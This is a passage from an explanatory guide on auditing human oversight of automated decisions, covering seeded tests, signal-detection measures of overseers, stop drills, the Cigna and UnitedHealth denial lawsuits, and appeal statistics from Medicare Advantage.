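Planting correct refusals is an inefficient way to measure the false-override rate, because overseers change so few of them. If they wrongly changed two out of 100, the interval would run from 0.6% to 7%. Having a senior colleague recheck every real override works better. In 50 days, the overseers handle 5,000 real refusals and override about 245, including about 95 refusals that were correct. Those 95 are 2% of the 4,750 correct refusals, with an interval of 1.6% to 2.4%, and the colleague rechecks only 245 files.

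The main weakness of seeded tests is that they use errors somebody has already found. Errors nobody has noticed are probably harder to catch, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high. The assessor should also randomly sample refusals that overseers approved and have someone investigate each one from scratch.

### Separating skill from reluctance

An overseer may fail to correct an error because she can't recognise it, or because she suspects it but hesitates to act. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each file gives the overseer an impression of how likely the decision is to be wrong, and that she overrides the decision when this impression is strong enough. Wrong decisions give stronger impressions on average, but some correct decisions seem more suspect than some wrong ones.

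Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how far the overseer's threshold for overriding lies from the midpoint between them. With d for the detection rate and f for the false-override rate:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

criterion = −½ × [z(d) + z(f)]

The function z, available in spreadsheets, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the agency's overseers, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so their sensitivity is about 2.3 and their criterion about 0.9. Someone who overrides at random has a sensitivity of zero, so these overseers tell wrong decisions from correct ones well, but they need fairly strong evidence before they override.

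An equally skilled team with a lower threshold might catch 80% of errors and wrongly change 7% of correct decisions. Its sensitivity would also be 2.3, but its criterion would be 0.3. If a team's sensitivity is low, it probably needs better information or more time. If its criterion is too high, the agency should look at its targets and at what happens to reviewers whose overrides turn out to be wrong.

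Because 95% of the system's decisions are correct, overseers have good reason to want strong evidence before changing one, so a high criterion is not always a fault. If wrong refusals and wrong grants do equal harm, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the odds that a decision is correct, divided by the sensitivity. Here that is ln(19) ÷ 2.3, or about 1.3. Overseers with that criterion would catch only 45% of errors but would wrongly change fewer than 1% of correct decisions, leaving about 3,460 wrong decisions per 100,000 instead of 3,900. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong grant, the best criterion for reviewing refusals falls to about 0.8, close to what the overseers already use. An assessor should calculate the best criterion before recommending more overrides.

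The formulas assume that both groups of impressions form bell curves of equal width. A phone call that settles a case doesn't fit this assumption, so the two numbers are better for comparing teams or months than for describing any one overseer exactly.

### The system alone, the person alone, and both

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, people take over when the system fails. In error detection, they find and correct bad outputs. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A test seeded with known errors measures error detection, but testing for synergy requires comparing their joint performance with that of each alone.

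*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed making tests of oversight compulsory for every high-risk use of AI. In the simplest version, the assessor compares the results of oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. An article in *The Parliament Magazine* called for randomised controlled trials as part of the AI Act's conformity assessments, but the Act as adopted does not require them.

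The benefits agency could run a trial on closed applications whose right answers have been independently established. The system decides all of them. The assessor then randomly divides the files between staff who see the system's output and staff who don't, and nobody reads the same file twice. If staff who see the output make more mistakes than the system, their review is adding errors. If they make more mistakes than staff who don't see it, the output is misleading them.

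Because errors are rare, such a trial needs many files. To have an 80% chance of detecting that oversight cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.9%, the agency needs about 3,200 files, each with both the system's decision and an overseer's. It can use fewer files by including extra wrong decisions and then weighting the results to match the real caseload. Testing is harder for employers because they never find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

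The two proposals differ on what should follow a failed test. Walter's policy brief would limit or prohibit human oversight that doesn't prevent harm or makes it worse. The magazine article would stop an organisation from using a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent the system's biases. For decisions about benefits, the article's rule is safer, because removing ineffective overseers would leave a faulty system to decide alone.

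Testing can also improve oversight. Walter describes an online experiment in which explaining a biased algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition of the bias and the decisions themselves. An overseer at the agency rarely learns whether a refusal she approved was right, so the planted cases may be the only regular feedback she gets.

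### Drills and follow-up checks

A drill of the stop function should test whether anyone decides to use it, as well as whether it works. The assessor could send the duty manager five test cancellations, all for the same reason, and time how long she takes to halt refusals. If she gives the order at 10:20 and the software stops at 10:22, but 60 refusal letters already at the printer still go out that afternoon, the agency has failed the drill.

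A realistic drill only needs to halt refusals for one morning. Caseworkers should decide that morning's doubtful applications without the system, so that the agency finds out whether they still can. The agency should hold at least one drill while the usual manager is on leave.

To check that cancelled decisions stay cancelled, the assessor can pick 60 random cancellations that are at least 90 days old. For each, she checks the payments, the corrected data and the outside bodies that received the original decision, and phones the claimant. If all 60 decisions have stayed cancelled, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. As a rule of thumb, when a check finds no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the number of cases.

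### What 1.2 seconds per claim revealed

Review times can show that oversight is token even when nobody knows which decisions were wrong. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Its PxDx system compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. If the claim doesn't match the list, it goes to a company doctor for denial. According to the records, doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that denying a batch of 50 claims took 10 seconds.

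That amounts to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. An auditor could have spotted the problem from the caseload alone. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. When policyholders sued, the company called their lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

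Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, defended it on different grounds, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that manual reviews would be an "administrative hassle" requiring many more doctors. If the list is medically sound, a doctor's review may add little. But then the list determines the outcome, and a letter signed by a doctor misleads the patient about who considered the claim.

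Short review times are stronger evidence of poor oversight than long ones are of careful oversight. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a file may stay open for ten minutes while the overseer does something else. The benefits agency could time 20 genuine checks, use the shortest as its minimum, and count how many approvals took less time. An average would hide a pattern in which overseers study a few files and approve the rest without checking them. The log should also show whether the overseer opened the payment record.

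### Where the insurers' cases stand

No court has yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge did so partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. An organisation that promises human review may therefore have to prove that the review took place.

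Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists an order of dismissal from 13 August 2026, but the case continues with two named plaintiffs. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed later that month, puts Cigna's document production at nearly 2.1 million pages. Under its proposed schedule, the two sides would argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case can become a class action. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

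The case against UnitedHealth, filed in November 2023, concerns a target tied to its nH Predict tool. The tool compares patients with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care they need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, cites internal documents that set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projected days. Staff who missed the goal risked discipline. Such a target can make the tool's estimate the actual decision, however long staff spend on each file. UnitedHealth has maintained that the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage.

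In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed breach-of-contract claims against UnitedHealth to go ahead (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). An order in March 2026 requires the company to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed its AI tool to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group*). By August the two sides were arguing over a late defence about insurance prices. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that expert reports and the class-action motion were still to come.

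In some of these lawsuits, insurers deny that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that this can be difficult to disprove. A record of each decision that names any system involved would show whether an algorithm was used.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The best public figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage. These private insurance plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, America's public health insurance for older and disabled people, and require patients to get the insurer's approval in advance for many expensive treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests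 in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

The reversed denials make up only 9.3% of all denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every denial that nobody appealed was right, to about 98%, if all of those were wrong. Appeals data alone can't narrow that range, so they don't show that four in five denials were wrong.

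A reversal doesn't always mean that the original decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked necessary documents. A failed appeal doesn't prove the insurer right either. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna, appealed after it refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect one. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

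The share of appeals that succeed also depends on how the appeals process works. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, but only 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors suggest that this may encourage insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal.

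The fall from 81% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 may not be a trend. The newer figure covers only standard requests at six insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. In the public reports behind the newer figure, insurers don't have to state how many appeals they received, so a reversal rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. Neither set of figures shows how many denials involved AI.

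The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate has the same flaw. Potter explains that the figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is about two in every 1,000 patients, and they may have had the strongest cases or families with time to appeal.

A similar share of reviews could succeed even if the benefits agency made far fewer errors. Suppose 5% of the 25,000 refusals it sends out each year are wrong. If a fifth of the wrongly refused claimants ask for a review, but only one in 200 of the correctly refused claimants do, the agency receives about 370 requests. If reviewers decide them all correctly, 68% succeed. To estimate the error rate, the agency has to investigate unchallenged refusals too. If it picked 500 of these at random and found 20 wrong, it could put the error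 rate among unchallenged refusals at between 2.6% and 6.1%.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must report how many complaints they received about content moderation and how many decisions they reversed. They must separately report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Separate reporting is sensible because users may never complain when a platform wrongly removes their posts. An assessor should still ask how the platform measured its error rate and whether it sampled uncontested removals.

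### Records an auditor should demand

An auditor should ask for the underlying records instead of the organisation's summaries, and choose her own samples, because overall totals can hide a problem in one kind of case. For example, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that insurers deny requests for care after a hospital stay much more often than requests in general.

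| Record | What the auditor can work out from it |
|---|---|
| When overseers opened and decided each case, and what evidence they opened | The share of approvals too fast to be genuine checks |
| Planted cases, with the right answers and every result | The detection rate, with its interval |
| Every override, and a senior colleague's recheck | The false-override rate, sensitivity and criterion |
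| Investigations of randomly chosen decisions that nobody challenged | The errors that overseers and complaints both miss |
| Numbers of decisions, review requests and reversals, by type of case and reason | How many people use the right to a review, and which errors recur |
| Stop drills and follow-up checks on cancellations | How long a stop takes, what escapes it, and whether cancellations last |
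| Overseers' targets, scorecards and disciplinary rules | Whether the organisation penalises disagreement with the system |

The documents in the last row are easy to forget, but they provided the most revealing evidence in both insurer cases. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The auditor should also ask about tests that the organisation started and abandoned, since it may have kept only those with flattering results.

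### The 2027 action on automated hiring

European employers may soon have to produce some of these records. On 11 November 2026, the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment, including decisions by AI, as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, which will focus on tools that screen candidates. Participating data protection authorities will examine how employers respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and candidates' right of access to information about them. Each national authority decides whether to join, so employers in some countries may not be contacted.

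The authorities have not yet published their method. *Automated Recruitment*, a December 2026 guide from the compliance company Privacy Track, says it may be a questionnaire or an audit guide, and expects some authorities to only gather facts while others open investigations. The guide advises employers to check how often reviewers depart from the tool's recommendation, and whether they have the data, time and authority to depart from it. It also warns that a tool can determine the outcome without rejecting anyone, by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view.

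Authorities that rely only on a questionnaire would probably miss employers who wrongly believe that a person makes their decisions, as many that the ICO interviewed did. Authorities should also ask for the logs of rejected candidates. An employer can prepare by planting 30 strong applications with garbled interview transcripts, so that the tool gives them low scores. If managers reject all 30 without opening the recordings, the employer has good evidence that the tool is deciding whom to reject. The employer should tell managers beforehand that such tests take place, and withdraw the planted applications before they take an interview slot from a real candidate.
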